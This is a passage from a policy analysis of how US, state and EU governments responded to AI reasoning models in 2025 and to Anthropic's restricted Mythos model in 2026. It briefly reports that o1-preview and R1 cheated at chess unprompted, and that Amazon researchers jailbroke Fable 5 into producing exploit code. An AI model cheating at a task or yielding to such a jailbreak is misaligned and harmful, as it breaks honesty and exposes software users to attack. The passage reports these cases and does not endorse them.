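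The app's success and the panic came within days of each other, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. Both gave politicians a reason to care even if they knew nothing about benchmarks. Fortune's *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025), published during the sell-off, presented R1 as a possible threat to American dominance, which is much easier to explain than a rise in mathematics scores.

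DeepSeek's Chinese origin best explains what officials then did. At the end of January, OpenAI gave free users a reasoning model, o3-mini, and no member of Congress proposed to ban it from federal phones. In an interview reported in Fortune's *Congressman sponsoring DeepSeek ban says China has ‘tried many, many’ times*, Gottheimer based his case for the ban on past Chinese attempts to infiltrate the United States through software. The TikTok law also suggests that a popular Chinese app can draw a device ban without an advance in AI or a fall in share prices.

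The reaction to R1 gives the visibility explanation some support, because officials acted once the public was paying attention. It supports the threat explanation more strongly, because data protection authorities and government IT departments already had the power to restrict an app and saw a familiar danger in this one. It is weaker evidence against habituation than it first appears, since the strong reaction was to a Chinese product and a market crash, and officials said little about the advance in reasoning.

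### A popular product that changed little policy

OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT on 25 March 2025. People had been able to make pictures from written descriptions since 2022, but this tool followed instructions better and could produce legible text. Users turned family photographs into scenes in the style of Studio Ghibli, a Japanese animation company. OpenAI said more than 130 million people made over 700 million images in the first week. By contrast, few free users ever chose a reasoning model.

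Politicians saw the images, but no new law or public body is known to have resulted. On 27 March the White House posted a picture of an immigration arrest, drawn in the same style. In Japan's parliament, an opposition member asked about the trend, and an education ministry official replied that imitating a style did not in itself infringe copyright.

Stanford HAI's timeline of the year's main policy news includes neither the image generator nor R1. It does include the Take It Down Act, an American law against publishing sexual images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. The Senate passed the bill in February, before the image generator existed, so it was not a response to that tool. Trump signed the bill on 19 May, less than two months after the generator's launch.

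Wide use without a policy reaction counts against the simplest form of the visibility explanation. The image generator is a mild example, because it gave officials little new to worry about. It shows that popularity alone is not enough to prompt a reaction, but not whether a popular product that also contained a large advance would prompt one.

Policymakers responded faster to a death than to either product's popularity. On 26 August the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Three weeks later a Senate subcommittee chaired by Hawley heard from the boy's father and other parents. The teenager had been using GPT-4o, not a reasoning model. In October Newsom signed a law on companion chatbots, though a state senator had introduced the bill before the lawsuit.

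### California's experts cite o1 and o3

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of experts for advice. They published a draft in March 2025 and the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), on 17 June. The report is the clearest case of reasoning models influencing an official American document on safety. In a section on what had changed since the veto, the experts write that models had "rapidly improved", attribute much of the progress to step-by-step reasoning and to extra computation while a model answers, and name o1, o3 and R1 as examples.

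They also had better evidence of danger than Newsom had seen in September 2024, when OpenAI still doubted that its model could help novices make a biological weapon. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. In May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. By June o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test of practical laboratory questions. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning level for cyberattacks.

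Most of this evidence came from the companies that made the models, and results on a written test do not prove that a model can help someone build a weapon. But the evidence was more specific than a score on a mathematics exam, and it concerned a danger that a governor could explain to voters. Bommasani and colleagues call the evidence on these risks inconclusive, which is one reason they recommend rules that would produce more evidence.

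The draft's reviewers included Yoshua Bengio, the former OpenAI director Helen Toner, and Peter Salib, one of the three legal scholars who had called for immediate action three days after the o3 announcement. Specialists' early attention to o3 reached government in this way several months later.

The report takes no position on particular bills. It recommends that developers disclose more about their safety practices and test results, that outsiders check their claims, that the law protect employees who report dangers, and that governments collect reports of harmful incidents. It also warns against relying on a single threshold such as computing power. Newsom had requested the report before o3 existed, so o3 explains some of its contents but not the decision to write it.

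### The Senate rejects a ban on state AI laws

In May, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, which could have prevented California from acting on the advice. *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (Office of Governor Newsom, 2025) presented the experts' report as California's alternative. The state laws it described as under threat dealt with faked sexual images and scam calls to the elderly, not frontier models.

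On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on state AI regulation. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, proposed the amendment after a compromise with Ted Cruz fell apart. She wanted to protect children online and preserve a Tennessee law that shields musicians from AI imitation. Many Republican governors and state attorneys general also objected to losing their power to regulate AI.

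The governing coalition had agreed easily on cancelling Biden's order, but the vote showed that many Republicans were unwilling to stop their own states from acting. Most of the senators' concerns were about harms that were familiar before o1. At least one House member was concerned about future capabilities. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the budget bill, said afterwards that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years, and that tying the states' hands could be dangerous.

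### SB 53

Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, 18 days after OpenAI announced o3, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee considered in April protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster, but it did not require safety plans. In his statement for the committee's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), Wiener argued, without mentioning o3, that California's leadership mattered more because the new federal administration was "shredding the guardrails".

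He expanded the bill in early July, about three weeks after the experts' report and a week after the Senate vote in Washington. Encode AI (2025), an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, said the new provisions drew on the experts' recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September.

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the figure that Biden's order and SB 1047 had also used. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must:

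- publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- publish the results of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model;
- regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models inside the company.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. They must not punish employees responsible for safety who report serious dangers.

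SB 53 is much milder than SB 1047. Wiener no longer sought to prohibit the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk, or to require a means of shutting a model down. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* calls the law a pared-down successor. During the summer, Wiener also dropped the requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic supported the bill, while several technology trade groups opposed it or asked for changes. The final votes were 59 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate.

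The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), refers to "advances in AI model capabilities" but names no model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a briefing for legislators for a hearing on 11 September, lists o3 and R1 as frontier models and cites o3's results in programming and science. It also describes AI models that tried to cheat when they were losing at chess. In the experiment it cites, the models that did so without prompting were o1-preview and R1.

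One clause of the law fits the new way of training models, because it requires developers to count the computation used for reinforcement learning and other later training when they calculate whether a model exceeds the threshold. They do not have to count the computation a model uses to answer questions, so the law leaves open part of the gap that o1 had exposed. The state's technology department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year.

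Newsom gave other reasons for signing. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of Governor Newsom, 2025) credits the experts' report, criticises the federal government for failing to pass a comprehensive policy, and mentions no reasoning model. The bill's main ideas also predate o1. *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, February 2024), on SB 1047, already describes safety rules for the largest models and a public computing cluster. o3 probably made SB 53 easier to justify, but Wiener would have had a vetoed bill to revive and Newsom a promise to keep even without it.

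### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which state legislators passed on 12 June, was also inspired by SB 1047, according to Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to RAISE the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025). A press release by its sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, on the New York State Senate website links to OpenAI's safety report on o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, so the released version of o3 was part of the public case for the bill, though not its origin.

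Governor Kathy Hochul approved the act on 19 December (BillTrack50, 2025). According to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will enforce the rules. New York State Senate amendments then replaced the original text with a version whose findings repeat parts of California's SB 53 almost word for word. California's law influenced the final act more than any particular model did.

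The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose models on 10 July, two months late. The code is voluntary, but following it is one way for a company to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act. The safety chapter takes account of how o1 and o3 work, though it does not single them out. When companies that sign the code test a model for dangerous abilities, they must vary how much computation it uses to answer, so that they do not underestimate what it can do. The newer safeguards that the chapter says a company might use include ways to make a model's written reasoning transparent. The drafters had evidently learned from reasoning models, but the AI Act had already obliged them to produce a code.

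### Did o3 get as much time as ChatGPT?

Biden signed his executive order 334 days after ChatGPT's release. The same period for o3 ended on 19 November 2025. SB 53 became law within that period, on day 283, which might suggest that o3 drew a reaction about as quickly as ChatGPT had.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Days after o1-preview | Days after o3 announcement | Start of the process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
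| 12 June | New York legislature passes the RAISE Act | 273 | 174 | Bill of March 2025, inspired by SB 1047 |
| 17 June | California experts' report | 278 | 179 | Newsom's request, September 2024 |
| 10 July | EU code of practice | 301 | 202 | AI Act, 2024 |
| 23 July | Trump's AI action plan | 314 | 215 | Executive order, January 2025 |
| 2 August | EU duties on general-purpose models take effect | 324 | 225 | AI Act, 2024 |
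| 29 September | SB 53 becomes law | 382 | 283 | SB 1047, February 2024 |
| 19 December | Hochul approves the RAISE Act | 463 | 364 | Bill of March 2025, inspired by SB 1047 |

The result depends on the starting point. If the count starts from o1-preview, the first model of this kind that the public could use, the window closed on 12 August 2025, and SB 53 came 48 days later. Using GPT-4 as the comparison is stricter still. Biden's order followed GPT-4 by 230 days, and the same period after the o3 announcement ended on 7 August 2025.

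The EU's duties on developers pass all of these tests except the strictest, which allows 230 days from the release of o1-preview. But legislators had set the duties' start date, 2 August 2025, in the AI Act before OpenAI released o1. A measure can therefore fall inside the window because of a timetable set earlier, not because it was a reaction to the model.

Policymakers were also acting on frontier AI before o3. In the 334 days that ended with the o3 announcement, Colorado passed its law on AI discrimination, the EU's AI Act came into force and California's legislature approved SB 1047. State legislators were passing more than a hundred AI laws a year, so almost any period of that length would contain something that looked like a reaction.

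The case that o3 influenced policy would be stronger if there were evidence that it changed someone's plans. Wiener's bill gained its safety rules after the experts' report, not in the weeks after o3, and the report was a response to his earlier defeat. The references to o3 in the report and the committee analysis show that it served as evidence in a debate already under way, but not that it started the debate or decided the outcome.

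SB 53 is also one state's law, whereas Biden's order applied nationwide. The closest federal equivalents in this period were the action plan of 23 July and three executive orders that Trump signed the same day, on data centres, exports and government purchases of AI. The plan called for federal experts to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, but it did not restore Biden's reporting rule.

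## 2026: a restricted model brings a fast reaction

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not plan to release it to the public. Most of the explanations for the limited policy reaction to o1 and o3 would have predicted little reaction in Washington this time too. Hardly anyone could try the model, Trump's coalition was in office, midterm elections were due in November, and officials had been hearing AI announcements for more than three years.

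Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June, 56 days after the announcement. Biden signed his order 334 days after ChatGPT's release. Counting 56 days from the o3 announcement gives 14 February 2025, three days after Vance's speech in Paris.

### A model for defenders only

Most software contains mistakes, and some of them, called vulnerabilities, let an attacker steal data or take over a machine. Code that takes advantage of a vulnerability is called an exploit. Until recently, few people had the skill to find serious vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands that nobody knew about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It had found nearly all of them without human guidance and written exploits for many.

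Anthropic gave the model to companies including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It wanted them to repair their systems before attackers had a similar tool. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, when the company invited about 150 more organisations to join.

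These are Anthropic's figures about its own model, and a reputation for owning the most dangerous model can be good for business. But other people could check some of the claims. Anthropic reported flaws to the software's makers, who could verify them, and published technical details of some that the makers had already fixed.

### Briefings, a phone call and a cancelled ceremony

Anthropic had briefed senior officials before the announcement. Its co-founder Jack Clark publicly confirmed this, and Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026) quotes him as explaining that "the government has to know about this stuff". Cyber Daily also reported that software makers had yet to fix 99% of the vulnerabilities. Officials therefore had a reason to act quickly, which a mathematics score could not have given them.

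The Hill's *Anthropic’s Mythos puts DC, Wall Street on high alert* (2026) reported on 14 April that several agencies were already assessing the model and that alarm had spread to the financial industry. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who had helped write the administration's AI action plan, told The Hill that many officials were only now realising that AI had not levelled off, though some of them had predicted the summer before that it would. He said the administration "was not prepared to deal with this".

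If Ball is right, some officials ignored o3 and its successors because they expected progress to stop, not because they had considered the risks and accepted them. GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, and that may have encouraged this belief. But Ball was giving his impression as one former insider, and he named no officials. His account also can't explain the Biden administration's inaction, since Ben Buchanan expected rapid progress and still no new safety rule followed.

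The White House first used informal pressure. In early May it opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to the model from about 50 companies to 120, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, a column whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's own, was using the model to look for flaws in Microsoft's products.

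On 5 May, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, test their models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that the center had already completed more than 40 evaluations and that developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none. The notice does not mention Mythos, and MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* traces the agreements to similar ones that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in August 2024, under Biden. Mythos may have hastened the new agreements, but they are weaker evidence of its influence than what came next.

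Some officials had begun to talk of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May but called off the ceremony. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that prominent technology executives had objected, and quotes Trump's explanation that he "didn't like certain aspects of it". David Sacks, who had by then left his post as Trump's AI adviser, was reportedly among those who telephoned the president, according to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026). The draft had given the government up to 90 days to examine a model, but the final version cut this to 30, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, a post on LessWrong.

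### What the June order asks for

Executive Order 14409, published as Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director would use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The same agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could:

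- ask whether a model they were building was covered;
- give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner received the model;
- work with the government to choose those partners.

Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorised a compulsory licence or approval for new models.

The order placed firmer requirements on the government itself. It gave CISA 30 days to issue binding directives on defending civilian agencies' computers. The Treasury had the same deadline to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies would coordinate finding and repairing vulnerabilities. Trump also told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

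The order doesn't name Mythos, but its content and timing make the connection hard to doubt. A summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) cites an article about the model. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it had worked with the government on the order's approach for ten weeks, so that work began around 21 April, two weeks after the Mythos announcement.

The scope of Trump's order is even better evidence. It tests models only for hacking, the one danger that Mythos had demonstrated. Biden's order had also covered biological weapons and the evasion of human control. On 10 June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for compulsory tests in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and the automation of AI research.

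### A memorandum about something else

Three days later Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive for the military and the intelligence agencies. Most of it is about using more AI, sooner, so it doesn't fit well as part of the reaction to Mythos. It gave agencies 120 days to change their buying procedures so that staff could quickly get the most advanced models from several suppliers. GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes the memorandum as a push for speed combined with protection against foreign theft.

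NSPM-11 also replaced Biden's October 2024 security memorandum, which included a plan for testing frontier models before release. The new memorandum requires testing too, but mainly to make sure AI works reliably for the agencies that use it.

Two clauses of NSPM-11 seem to come from a dispute with Anthropic. The company had refused to change its Pentagon contract to allow "all lawful use" of its models, and since February the Defense Department had been trying to designate it a "supply chain risk". One clause requires agencies to ensure that no company can switch off or alter an AI system that the armed forces depend on. The other tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The law firm Crowell & Moring pointed out the second clause to its clients in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026).

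The memorandum's main deadlines passed on 3 September and 3 October. One of the documents due was a classified annex, so the public can judge only part of what the agencies did.

### Fable 5 goes offline

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for general use. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5, built on the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was available only to trusted partners.

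Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It barred foreign nationals from accessing either model without a licence, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not immediately check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that the letter gave no details of the danger. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said the process should be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

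Researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic partner, had found a jailbreak (a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards). Fable 5 had then identified several vulnerabilities and produced code to exploit one of them. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to the White House.

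Anthropic later repeated the work with other models and concluded that there had been little to fear. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic was defending its own product, but if its tests were sound, the government withdrew Fable 5 over something customers could already do with rival products.

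The Commerce Department also stretched its powers. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely over the internet was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let the department control remote access, which suggests legislators thought it lacked the power. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

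The restrictions lasted 18 days. On 26 June the department restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic meanwhile trained a new filter that it says blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though the filter also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The department ended the controls on 30 June, and Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) lists the directive as revoked.

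### How voluntary is voluntary?

OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to all its customers on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead gave the model to a small group of approved customers. Sam Altman told his followers the restriction was "bad news". By 8 July the administration had agreed to a broad launch.

No law obliged OpenAI to wait. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argues that OpenAI had certainly noticed what happened to Anthropic, and that the export controls were an implicit threat to every developer. The LessWrong post had called the order a compulsory licence in disguise, based only on the order's text. In practice, a company can hardly refuse a government that has just taken a competitor's product off the market. But a licence has published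 criteria and a right of appeal, and a developer dealing with the White House that summer had neither.

Officials finished the framework in early August and showed it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House on 4 August. The companies agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), but the administration did not publish it. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them", an official says in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) discussed how little outsiders knew about it.

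The known details come from people whom officials had briefed. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. No single agency is in charge, and during the 30-day review a developer must keep the model in a secure environment, limit its employees' access and log who uses it.

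The framework leaves out all open models, even though anyone can remove their safeguards. Leaving them out makes more sense as a concession to the companies and officials who want American open models to compete with Chinese ones than as a way to keep hacking tools from criminals.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Days after Mythos Preview | Whom it bound | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 May | Testing agreements with three developers | 28 | Nobody by law | No known change |
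| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 | 56 | Federal agencies | Framework finished in August |
| 5 June | NSPM-11 | 59 | Security agencies and, through contracts, their suppliers | Last main deadline passed on 3 October |
| 12 June | Export-control directive | 66 | Anthropic | Revoked on 30 June |
| 26 June | Request to limit GPT-5.6 | 80 | Nobody by law | Broad launch approved by 8 July |
| 4 August | Framework for reviewing models | 119 | Nobody by law | Unpublished in mid-October |

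The directive was the only measure that legally restricted a developer's release of a model, and it ended within three weeks. By December 2026 the United States still had no federal law requiring developers to test frontier models or report the results.

### Why Mythos and not o3

The size of the advance may explain part of the difference in reaction between Mythos and o3, but nobody can say how much. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview scored substantially higher than its next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. But o3 had also far outscored earlier models on its own tests, and there is no common scale for comparing progress in mathematics with progress in hacking.

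The evidence from Mythos bore more directly on security than the evidence from o3. o3 had solved problems that mathematicians and programmers had set as tests, and officials had to work out what that might mean for security. Mythos had found flaws in software that governments, banks and hospitals were using at the time. Ted Lieu had asked in 2024 what threat or harm Congress was supposed to stop, and these flaws were an answer that didn't depend on predictions.

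Existing agencies were also already responsible for dealing with the danger. CISA and the NSA had defended computers against hackers for years, and the Treasury worked with banks on the same problem. They had staff who understood what an unrepaired flaw could do, and procedures for dealing with one. No agency had a comparable duty to respond when a model became better at mathematics. Even the Commerce Department, which had to stretch its authority to stop Fable 5, already had an export-control system it could use.

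Anthropic's warning was more credible because the company gave up sales by holding the model back. OpenAI had rated o1 a medium risk for weapons and released it the same day. Just Security reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, blamed the June directive on Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering." Even if the fears were exaggerated, LeCun was assuming that the warnings influenced officials.

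Developers also warned about biological weapons in spring 2025, and the government has agencies that deal with biological threats. But the companies still released their models, the evidence was less direct, and Trump issued no order like the one of June 2026. A developer's warning and a responsible agency were not enough to bring about such an order. The demonstration on real software, the decision to withhold the product, or both seem to have made the difference in 2026, but one case is not enough to tell which.

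Public use played a smaller part than the visibility explanation suggests. Officials began work on the order while only selected organisations had Mythos. The harshest measure followed the public release of Fable 5, but a report from Amazon prompted it, not the public's experience of the model. Wide availability mattered because it might give attackers the same abilities.

The reaction is also hard to reconcile with habituation, at least among officials. More than three years after ChatGPT, another announcement from an AI company still prompted several agencies to start work. The approaching midterm elections didn't stop them either, though an executive order takes much less of a politician's time than an act of Congress.

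### Other reasons to act in 2026

Officials may have reacted to Mythos because it added to evidence that had been building up. o3's successors had kept improving, and the government's own testers had examined dozens of models. Research on focusing events suggests that policy tends to change as experience of a problem accumulates. Ball's account fits this, since a belief that AI had levelled off must have become harder to defend with each release. But gradual learning does not explain why work on the order began within about two weeks of one announcement, or why the order dealt almost entirely with hacking. The earlier buildup more plausibly explains how fast officials could act, because a testing centre and agreements with developers were already in place, whereas Biden's staff had started with neither.

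Public anger at data centres was also growing, and Platformer thought it was setting the administration against its own voters, but the measures show little sign that it shaped them. A president who wanted to calm those voters would have had more to gain from acting on electricity bills or water, and would have publicised what he did. Trump's officials instead wrote a classified test and a framework that voters could not read. The anger may still have weakened the people in the coalition who opposed all oversight.

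Sacks's departure is a better explanation. He had dismissed warnings about AI as the work of a "doomer industrial complex", and by early May he had moved from the White House to a council of outside advisers. That left officials who wanted a review of new models with one less opponent inside the White House. Yet he reportedly called Trump before the president postponed the signing, and the final order was weaker. His absence may have made an order easier to draft, but his remaining influence, and that of the executives who objected with him, helps explain why it was so limited.

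The quarrel with Anthropic explains some things that the threat explanation does not, starting with the contract clauses in NSPM-11, which have nothing to do with a model's ability to hack. It may also explain why the Commerce Department acted so abruptly in June, giving no written details and targeting one company when other developers' models could apparently do the same work. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) treats the end of the restrictions as an easing of a four-month standoff. But officials were expanding the government's own use of Mythos throughout the dispute, and the June order applied to every developer of a covered model. The dispute also gave officials no reason to ask OpenAI, which was on good terms with the Pentagon, to hold back GPT-5.6.
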